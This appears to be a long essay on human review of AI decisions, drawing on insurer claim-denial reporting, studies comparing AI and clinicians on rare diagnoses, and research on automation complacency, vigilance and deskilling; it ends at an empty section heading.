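When an expert approves an AI's decisions, the AI does the expert's job and the expert becomes the safeguard. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that this is a bad combination. They distinguish automation tools, such as automatic gearboxes, which replace the user's expertise, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useless without it. They argue that an automation tool that can't quite do the whole job also works badly as a collaboration tool, because it gets in the expert's way.

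Autor and Manyika's main example is the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in which seeing an AI's estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average. They blame the AI tool's design. The AI read scans as a radiologist would, but without the patient's history, and a radiologist who disagreed with it could only choose between its answer and their own. Two doctors who disagreed could have discussed why, and might have reached a third diagnosis.

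The experiment didn't test this explanation, because none of the radiologists had an AI they could question. Agarwal and colleagues instead blamed the way radiologists weighed the evidence, and their best routing rule gave most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone. A better-designed tool might have helped, but the experiment can't show that it would.

Autor and Manyika also compare two aids for pilots. An autopilot flies the aircraft until it can't, then returns control to a crew who may be startled and out of practice. A head-up display projects the plane's direction, pitch and speed onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who keeps flying and so stays in practice. If the display fails during a landing, there is no sudden handover, because the pilot is already flying. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays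 than with automatic landing systems. They don't say whether the landings were otherwise comparable, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A collaborative AI, in their account, would show its reasoning and its uncertainty, ask questions when unsure, and let the expert correct it. It would do what experts find hard, such as remembering every precedent, and leave context and moral judgement to them. For the worker with back pain, it would give the adjuster relevant information rather than a finished refusal. It might show three old claims in which numb feet turned out to mean nerve damage, and point out that nobody had asked this worker about numbness.

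Such a tool can be useful even if it is far from flawless, because the expert still does the work. Autor and Manyika don't want collaboration everywhere, and treat the office lift as a case where automation is better. In August 2025 they predicted that AI would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade, a forecast that may prove too cautious. Their argument for having AI advise experts, rather than make decisions for experts to approve, doesn't depend on it and applies wherever a person is still the last safeguard. But an adjuster who works every claim can't handle many more claims than before.

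### How many minutes a reviewer has

Approval is meant to solve that problem, since approving a decision is faster than making one. But the time available for each case shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on reviews, 230 days a year, has 82,800 minutes to divide among the year's cases.

| Decisions per reviewer per year | Decisions per day | Time for each |
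|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9 | 41 minutes |
| 10,000 | 43 | 8 minutes |
| 20,000 | 87 | 4 minutes |
| 50,000 | 217 | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 726,000 | 3,157 | 7 seconds |

Real insurers' loads fall within this range. One medical director, a doctor who rules on claims for an insurer, can decide 10,000 cases a year, according to testimony in a court case involving Aetna, cited by ProPublica. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that internal Cigna spreadsheets from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna called this the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former medical director there, understood it as the maximum.

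Day took longer than most of her colleagues and found mistakes in the files that nurses had prepared for her. In one, a nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. In another, the nurse entered a newborn's mother as the patient. Cigna put Day on a plan to raise her output and later described her as a disgruntled former employee. Her examples are anecdotes about human mistakes, but an AI's draft could contain the same kind of mistake, and a reviewer who read only the draft would miss it.

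The last row of the table projects over a full year the pace of another Cigna doctor, who refused 121,000 claims in two months. She used a system called PxDx, which flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match the diagnosis. Doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, former employees told ProPublica. According to company documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 87 doctors reviewing full time.

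Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. Either way, a doctor signed every refusal, but the signature alone added no medical judgement. Patients have sued in California, where the law requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the case raises the question of whether a person must do that review or an algorithm can. A judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025, and the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

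### Approving only the decisions that matter

Supporters of approval can reply that a person needs to review only the consequential decisions. If a reviewer has 10,000 cases a year and knows which 100 are the rare ones, spending one minute on each typical case leaves about 12 hours for each rare one. In the same total time, a reviewer who can't tell them apart has eight minutes for each case, whether it is a spinal injury or a cut hand.

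Someone therefore has to pick out the consequential decisions in advance, which is the recognition problem that routing rules already face.

Price is an easy but unreliable way to select which decisions a person should make. The tests and treatments on Cigna's PxDx list typically cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test that can help detect nerve damage from diabetes. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Cigna stresses that it decides after the patient has had the test, so it refuses only payment. But a patient who had to pay for one test may skip the next, and undetected nerve damage can cost far more than $135.

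Selecting by type of decision makes it easier to tell which decisions need a person. The state rules, for example, let nurses approve treatments but reserve refusals for doctors. But an approval can also do harm. Suppose a claims AI approves six weeks of physiotherapy for what looks like a strained back but is actually a damaged nerve. Because the AI approved the treatment, no doctor reviews the claim, and the worker loses six weeks in which a surgeon might have helped.

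How serious this weakness is depends on why a person should make the decision. Anyone who is dismissed, detained or refused treatment deserves a reason and someone answerable for the decision, however ordinary the case, so the type of decision is a good guide to where a person is needed for that purpose. It is a poor guide to where a person would catch rare errors, because the physiotherapy approval looks exactly like hundreds of correct ones.

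## Are people better than AI on rare cases?

Routing and human approval both rest on the assumption that a person would do better than AI on a rare case. The 10,000-case example used invented error rates for rare cases, 10% for people and 30% for AI. Most of the real comparisons come from medicine, where there are thousands of rare diseases and doctors often establish the correct diagnosis eventually.

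### Why AI has trouble learning rare cases

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the problem to a shortage of information, which they call the *curse of rarity*. Dangerous events on the road are so uncommon, and driving conditions so varied, that most driving data contain almost nothing about those events.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software works out how each example in a batch would change the network's settings, and then applies the average change. If the changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average, and each is about as large as a change from a dangerous example, the ordinary examples add only noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under these conditions, if one example in 10ʳ is dangerous, the variance of the average is at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the software counted only the dangerous examples.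 The random error in each step is therefore typically at least 1,000 times as large when one example in a million is dangerous, and at least ten times as large on a claims desk where one case in 100 is rare. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and most closely at the start.

Developers can partly correct an imbalance by giving rare examples more weight, but Liu and Feng report that this usually works when the ratio of common to rare examples is below 1,000 to one. In driving, the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance also grows as the system improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous events to learn from. Training only on dangerous events would remove the noise, but *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) points out that their rarity and complexity make them hard to identify.

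In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a different worry, that rare problems have little in common, so fixing one does not fix the next. He imagines a fire insurer that studies every big fire and finds a way to prevent others like it. Within a few years it has almost stopped the $5 million fires that used to happen once a year, and within a few decades the $25 million fires that happened once a decade. By then it has prevented 95% of fires, but the once-a-century fires have other causes and are as likely as ever. The insurer also no longer sees the smaller disasters that might have warned it.

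Wentworth applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a failure, he counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong. He counts each set of six many times, in different orders, but even the roughly 1.2 billion distinct sets are far too many to repair one at a time.

Readers of the essay objected that most of these failures are possible but very unlikely, and that big technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth replied that such software is still full of bugs, and that the companies survive because the bugs rarely kill anyone. Another reader argued that an AI that generalises well would also handle rare cases well, or would at least learn as it went. This last objection is more serious for modern AI. Wentworth's argument works only if the lesson from one rare case is no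 help with the next, which researchers can test.

### What people know, and how little they practise

People can draw on knowledge from outside the job. A driver who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows what it is and that it won't move out of the way. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. That figure slightly understates people's training, because a learner has already spent about 17 years watching how objects, dogs and pedestrians behave. Language models now have some of this advantage, since their developers train them on text about nearly every subject.

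People also see few examples of rare cases. Most clinicians may see only a few patients with rare diseases in their career, according to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. A specialist facing a rare case may therefore be relying on a lecture from 20 years ago. The long-tail hypothesis depends on general knowledge making up for this lack of practice, which it may or may not do.

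### The long-tail hypothesis tested on chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly in 2024, using the readings that the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had made without AI. The readings covered 324 past cases from Stanford's hospital. Each radiologist read between 30 and 120 cases and estimated the probability of each of 79 conditions.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with two AI models. CheXpert, from 2019, learned from 224,316 X-rays labelled for 12 conditions, and it can assess only those 12. CheXzero, from 2022, learned from more than 377,000 X-rays and doctors' reports on them, without disease labels. A user can therefore ask it about any condition they can describe in a short phrase.

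Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the benchmark was again the average opinion of a panel of chest specialists. The measure, *concordance*, uses pairs of patients to whom the panel gives different probabilities of having a condition. A reader gets one point for ranking the pair in the same order as the panel and half a point for giving both patients the same probability. For example, if the panel's estimates are 30% and 5%, a radiologist who answers 10% and 2% gets the full point. Concordance is the average score over all such pairs. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1, however common or rare the condition is.

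| Reader | Conditions it can assess | Average concordance on those | Average over all 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 | under 0.54 |

The last figure is calculated as if CheXpert guessed on the 67 conditions it never learned. On the 12 it did learn, it beat the radiologists, but its performance dropped sharply on the rarest four. The radiologists also did somewhat worse on rarer conditions. CheXzero's performance varied less, and it beat the radiologists on both common and rare conditions. CheXpert's results therefore fit the long-tail hypothesis well, but CheXzero's contradict it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the evidence was against the hypothesis, at least for reading chest X-rays.

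They cautioned that the panel could be wrong and that, even with a ranking, someone still has to choose the probability at which a doctor should act, which is especially hard for rare conditions. They also noted that for 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel never thought any patient was more likely than not to have the condition, so the test compared how readers ranked faint suspicions. Some conclusions also changed when Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the panel's.

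The half point for ties may also have lowered the radiologists' score. A radiologist who answers 0% for almost every patient, which is reasonable for a very rare condition, ties on most pairs and scores near 0.5. An algorithm that gives each image a slightly different score rarely ties. So part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.67 could come from radiologists rounding their answers.

### Newer models on difficult scans

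Both of those models are old, and general-purpose chatbots can now read scans too. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 cases chosen for their difficulty. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. A few months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases.

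Another set of difficult images gave the opposite result. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a regular quiz in which readers diagnose a patient from a picture and a short description. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* found that models did far better than physicians and that the two groups often disagreed.

Two differences between the tests may explain this. The quiz includes clinical text, which raised the models' accuracy by 28 to 42 percentage points compared with the image alone, whereas the RadLE cases were "spot diagnoses" from scans. The quiz is also public, so the models may have seen the answers in training, while CRASH Lab keeps the RadLE cases private. Both tests use cases chosen for difficulty rather than for rarity or high stakes.

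### Language models and rare diseases

Rare diseases fit the long-tail hypothesis more closely. Each affects fewer than one person in 2,000, but there are more than 7,000 of them. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRare, a system in which a language model searches medical literature and past cases, drafts a list of diagnoses and then looks for evidence against them.

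One study compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare and the physicians worked from the same standardised lists of symptoms for 163 patients at a Shanghai hospital. The physicians could use search engines but no AI tools. DeepRare's first answer was right for 64.4% of patients, and the physicians' first answer was right for 54.6%. With up to five answers allowed per patient, the figures were 78.5% and 65.6%.

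This is the best evidence that AI can beat specialists on rare cases, but the conditions favored DeepRare. The physicians could not examine or question the patients. From an initial 200 cases, the researchers dropped those that the physicians thought contained too little information, which are the cases where a doctor would have to find out more. DeepRare is also designed for patients whose doctors already suspect a rare disease. Zhao and colleagues describe screening by non-specialists, where someone must first suspect a rare disease, as future work.

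AI does worse when it has to do more of the job. *DxDirector* tested models that had to run the whole diagnostic process on 22,901 rare-disease cases, and the best was right 36.2% of the time. It did not compare the models with people. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study in which models tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible.

The result also depends on who AI is compared with. In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 78.9% of 152 cases from a Chinese repository, while physicians diagnosed only 26.3%, far below the specialists in Shanghai. In *AI Performs Good Enough*, Grawitch (2026) discusses a review by Takita and colleagues that covered medical diagnosis more broadly and found that AI did considerably worse than expert physicians and about as well as non-experts. Grawitch warns that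 such an average is a poor guide to a complicated case where one missed detail could do serious harm.

Traditional software can be harder for language models to beat than people are. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested language models on 5,213 published case reports and found them less accurate than traditional rare-disease programs. DeepRare's advantage therefore probably comes in large part from its tools and searches. With GPT-4o as its language model, DeepRare was right on 54.7% of cases in five public collections, compared with 26.1% for GPT-4o alone.

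### Whether one lesson carries over to the next disease

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) come close to testing Wentworth's argument in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*. They wrote an expert's diagnostic procedure in plain English and had a language model follow it on 50 practice cases. A second model looked for the step where each failed diagnosis had gone wrong and proposed a change to the procedure. Clinicians accepted a change only if it was medically sound and did not worsen results on the other practice cases. The process took 42 rounds.

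The finished procedure helped just as much with diseases outside the practice cases as with those in them, so not every rare disease needs its own fix. On 679 diseases that played no part in its development, the model's first answer was right 59.0% of the time with the procedure and its tools, and 25.9% without them. Rare diseases have different causes, but doctors investigate them in similar ways, so an improvement to the method carries over from one disease to another. Wentworth's argument may still hold for failures on cases that have no method in common.

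The improvement was greatest for diseases that Nguyen and colleagues could not match to a major rare-disease catalogue. They took this as a sign that a disease was recently described or poorly indexed. On 150 such cases, the model got 10.7% right alone and 60.7% with the procedure and tools. Better instructions alone made no difference. Under stricter scoring, the model got 6.0% right alone, 30.7% once it could consult medical sources, and 60.7% with the full procedure. The model mostly lacked a way to look things up and a good order for doing so.

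Real patients were much harder to diagnose. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the procedure on 515 people from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients whose doctors could not diagnose them. It ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. These results cannot be fairly compared with those of the network's own experts, who had diagnosed all 515, because the researchers chose only patients whom the network had diagnosed. The network's staff could also order tests and examine people.

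### Counting severe errors

Nearly all of these scores give a harmless mistake the same weight as a fatal one. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's five answers did not include the right disease. In 38.5% of them it had confused the disease with a close mimic, and in another 15.5% it had named a related disease. Such an error may not harm the patient if both diseases need the same treatment, but it could be as bad as any other if they need different ones.

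The second version of the RadLE test partly measures dangerous errors. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it covers 200 cases and 16 models, and each reader must state a level of confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two readers each answer 120 cases confidently and correctly. If one guesses confidently on the other 80 and gets them all wrong, that reader scores 400 out of 2,000, while one who says "I don't know" to all 80 scores 1,200.

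Radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the radiologists' advantage came from knowing when they might be wrong. A routing rule depends on an AI having the same ability. Several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The test also gives a missed haemorrhage the same penalty as a missed cyst.

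Yusuf Yesil, a doctor whose company sells medical AI, has summarised two studies of serious errors. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation with more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, in which radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when AI drafted their reports. This is encouraging for arrangements in which a person approves AI's drafts, but it does not show how AI would do alone.

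However, Yesil (2026), in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, reports that larger models with more computing power were more accurate on average but also more prone to confident errors that contradicted the evidence they were given. Suppose an upgrade cuts a model's errors from 20% of cases to 12%, but confident errors rise from 2% to 4%. If a doctor takes every case on which the model is unsure, only the AI's confident errors reach patients, and the upgrade doubles them.

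### How much people could add

Even if AI is better on average, people might still be right in some of the cases it gets wrong. Xu and colleagues, who gained only 0.4 percentage points from routing questions by confidence, also measured how often this happens. Their overall results imply roughly the following split.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41% | 28% |
| AI wrong | 9% | 22% |

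A rule for choosing between the AI's answer and a person's could gain at most the 8.9% of questions that only people got right, and the actual rule gained less than a twentieth of that. It is also easy to hand over the wrong questions. For every question that only people got right, there were about three that only AI got right, so a rule that handed over questions at random would lose about three correct answers for each one it gained.

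The limit applies only to choosing between existing answers. A person and an AI that discussed a question might find an answer that neither had given. The limit also depends on who the people are, and these were members of the public. Even so, they were better than AI at spotting social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

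The 8.9% is a share of questions, and it could represent almost any share of the harm. In the 10,000-case example, if AI and people make errors independently, AI would be wrong and a person right on about 48 typical cases and 27 rare ones, or 0.75% of the total. By Xu and colleagues' measure, people could add less than one percentage point. But those 75 cases account for about 90% of AI's expected loss, nearly all of it from the 27 rare ones. The share of harm could also be smaller than the share of questions, if people and AI failed on the same rare cases and differed only on low-stakes ones. Xu and colleagues weighted every question equally, so their study can't show which possibility is closer to the truth.

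### Rare cases on record and cases without precedent

Most of the diseases in these tests are rare in the clinic but well documented in the literature, so an AI that searches well can find a description of a disease that a doctor may never have seen. Searching doesn't help in the same way with a case unlike anything on record, because no description of it has been published.

Tests seldom include such cases because testers must know the correct diagnosis to mark an answer, so the disease must already be on record. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. The best answer for the first patient with one of them would have been that no known disease fits, but that answer earns no credit when the score counts correctly named diseases. Nguyen and colleagues' 150 poorly indexed cases are the closest to such cases. The model did badly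 on them from memory and well with tools, but the tools could help only because someone had already written about the disease.

AI can handle some new cases. ICT&Health's *DeepRare AI outperforms physicians in rare disease diagnosis* mentions popEVE, a system that can identify harmful DNA mutations that nobody has documented before. Although these mutations are new, judging whether a mutation is harmful is the task popEVE's developers built it for.

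An insurer's claims desk could meet both rare cases that are documented elsewhere and cases that are new to everyone. A back injury with numb feet may appear nowhere in the insurer's own records, but medical textbooks describe it, and a language model may well recognise it. If a new industrial chemical starts to damage workers' nerves, no textbook will describe the first few claims, and each may look like an ordinary strain. Someone would have to realise that none of the usual explanations fits. People may be better at this, but DeepRare's lead over five physicians was on known diseases, so it isn't evidence either way.

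## Can a person step in when the rare case comes?

Even if people are better than AI at recognising an unprecedented case, an adjuster still has to notice such a claim among hundreds of others, disagree with the AI about it, and have the skill and time to deal with it. Working beside an AI that does most of the job can make all of this harder.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

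Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. When an experienced operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level, but a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

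Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In plants under manual control, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time to prepare and can act only on minimal information.

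Watching the system is no easier. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Designers also install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its work.

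Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She recommended leaving some emergencies to automation, with automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds.

Later researchers have drawn from this problem the paradox that automation can be most dangerous when it works well nearly all the time, because people stop checking a system that has not failed for months, as they would not if they distrusted it. Whether the danger grows depends on how much their attention drops as the system improves. If AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is *e*(1 − *c*). Suppose an upgrade halves the AI's error rate from 10% to 5%, and the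 reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. Uncaught errors then rise from 2% of cases to 2.5%. If the upgrade had instead cut the error rate to 1%, uncaught errors would have fallen to 1% of cases even if the reviewer had stopped checking altogether.

The paradox is more serious when AI improves only on typical cases. In the 10,000-case example, AI gets 30 of the 100 rare cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors misses six, at a cost of 300,000. Suppose an upgrade removes every error on typical cases, saving less than 5,000, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors on rare ones. The reviewer then misses 21, at a cost of 1,050,000.

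### Why people miss what they seldom see

Psychologists study attention to rare events with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

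Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which readers missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Even rarer targets may be harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

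There are two possible reasons for such misses. People may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they may want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory calls the first ability *sensitivity* and the second threshold the *criterion*. If *H* is the share of targets a person reports, *F* is the share of harmless images they wrongly report, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

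sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Suppose a screener misses 7% of weapons and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags. With the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion for stopping a bag, the screener could miss 30% of weapons and wrongly stop only about 1.3% of harmless bags.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. So people who miss rare targets can often still distinguish them from non-targets, but have become reluctant to report them. Because most alarms would be false when targets are rare, this reluctance is sensible if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, but not if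 a miss can leave a patient paralysed.

Professionals shifted about as much as beginners. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they were right, perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Adjusters may wait years to learn how a claim turned out, so the effect could be weaker for them. The true average may also be smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

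Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. After testing 60 members of the public, they attribute most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. If so, the remedy would be shorter sessions or more interesting work, rather than encouraging people to raise the alarm more readily.

Reading a claim takes longer than looking at an X-ray of a bag, so these miss rates won't carry over directly. But if adjusters show the same tendency, it favours routing over approval. An adjuster who approves every draft in the 10,000-case example meets one rare case in every 100 claims. An adjuster who sees only the 575 claims that the routing rule passes on, 80 of them rare, meets one in every seven. Only about one in 470 of the claims that AI keeps is rare, so people who audit those claims may miss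 some of the rare ones.

It also weakens the argument for a looser routing rule. Sending people 20% of typical claims instead of 5% saved about 116,000 in the example, but only one in 22 of the claims that reach people would then be rare. If this raised people's error rate on rare claims from 10% to about 12.5%, the saving would disappear.

### Agreeing with an AI that is wrong

Even a reviewer who reads every claim carefully may accept the AI's mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications and gave some of them a more accurate AI than others. The recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on each application, were less likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation, and got better at working with it. Experienced recruiters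 accounted for most of the difference.

Dell'Acqua and others tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. They were also given a business problem that GPT-4 would probably get wrong, in which a spreadsheet suggested one answer and interview notes showed why it was misleading. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60–70% of those with AI. A current model might solve the problem easily, but the consultants who got it wrong with GPT-4 had accepted a plausible answer that they could have corrected from the notes.

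In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better. This gives some hope for rare cases, provided people are better at them. But most of these experiments did not test what happens when an AI that has been reliable starts to fail.

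In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. As a further clue that something was wrong, the researchers paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording.

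Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened first, gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Making people commit to an answer first is called *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to protect participants from the AI's errors.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At the start, participants did worse than the AI alone. As the AI failed, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it, as measured by the initial answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer. Those initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so some members of that group must have changed correct answers to wrong ones.

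On the last ten recordings, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer at once. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They tentatively suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. The judge-first group became less sure of their initial answers even though those answers were no less accurate. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

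The experiment was limited because there was no patient to examine, the AI always got worse in the same order, and nobody can tell how much of the final result came from the mismatched pictures. With 24 people in each group, the gap on the last ten recordings is a good reason not to rely on cognitive forcing, but not enough to show that it does harm. An AI that gets ten answers in a row wrong should be easier to catch than one that makes a few errors a year on spinal injuries, so reviewers at a real claims desk could find errors harder to spot.

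### Skills that fade and control that comes back too suddenly

A reviewer who rejects the AI's answer still has to find a better one, and may have lost the skill to do so through lack of practice. The best-known evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

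The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have been tired and searched less thoroughly, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after AI was introduced. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out.

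Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of software tools. In a quiz afterwards, those who had worked with AI scored 50% on average, and those who had worked without it scored 67%. The quiz came straight after a single session, so it can't show what happens over a career. Programmers who asked the AI to explain ideas did better than those who let it write the code, which suggests that how trainees use AI affects how much they learn.

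Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This supports what Bainbridge said about knowledge more than what she said about manual skill, and an adjuster's work depends almost entirely on knowledge.

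Handovers also take time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people riding in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour to take back control, with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and a car at that speed travels roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds. A designer who allows only enough time for the average driver will give the slowest ones too little.

Drivers who are supposed to keep watching may not be much better prepared. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and results also differed on whether drivers' mental workload changed.

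An adjuster rarely has to act within seconds, but needs time to understand the claim. If AI has handled a back injury claim for six months, the adjuster has to work out what the worker said, which treatments failed and what nobody checked. An AI summary would speed this up, but if the AI overlooked the worker's numb feet, its summary might leave them out for the same reason.

### How more automation changes what happens when it fails

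Most of this research compares people who have automation with people who don't, but Onnasch and colleagues (2014) asked what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A less automated system might only collect and analyse information, while a more automated one might also choose an action and carry it out.

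They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how closely the rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

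The pattern was strongest, at +0.68 and −0.90, in experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses what to do. This fits Autor and Manyika's argument that AI should advise experts rather than draft decisions for approval.

The results are less precise than they look. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped with a breakdown, and even fewer of those compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses what to do. Most participants were students. The rankings also show only the direction of a change, so nobody can use them to calculate how much worse a particular group of adjusters would do. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can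 foresee.

### When rare cases arrive together

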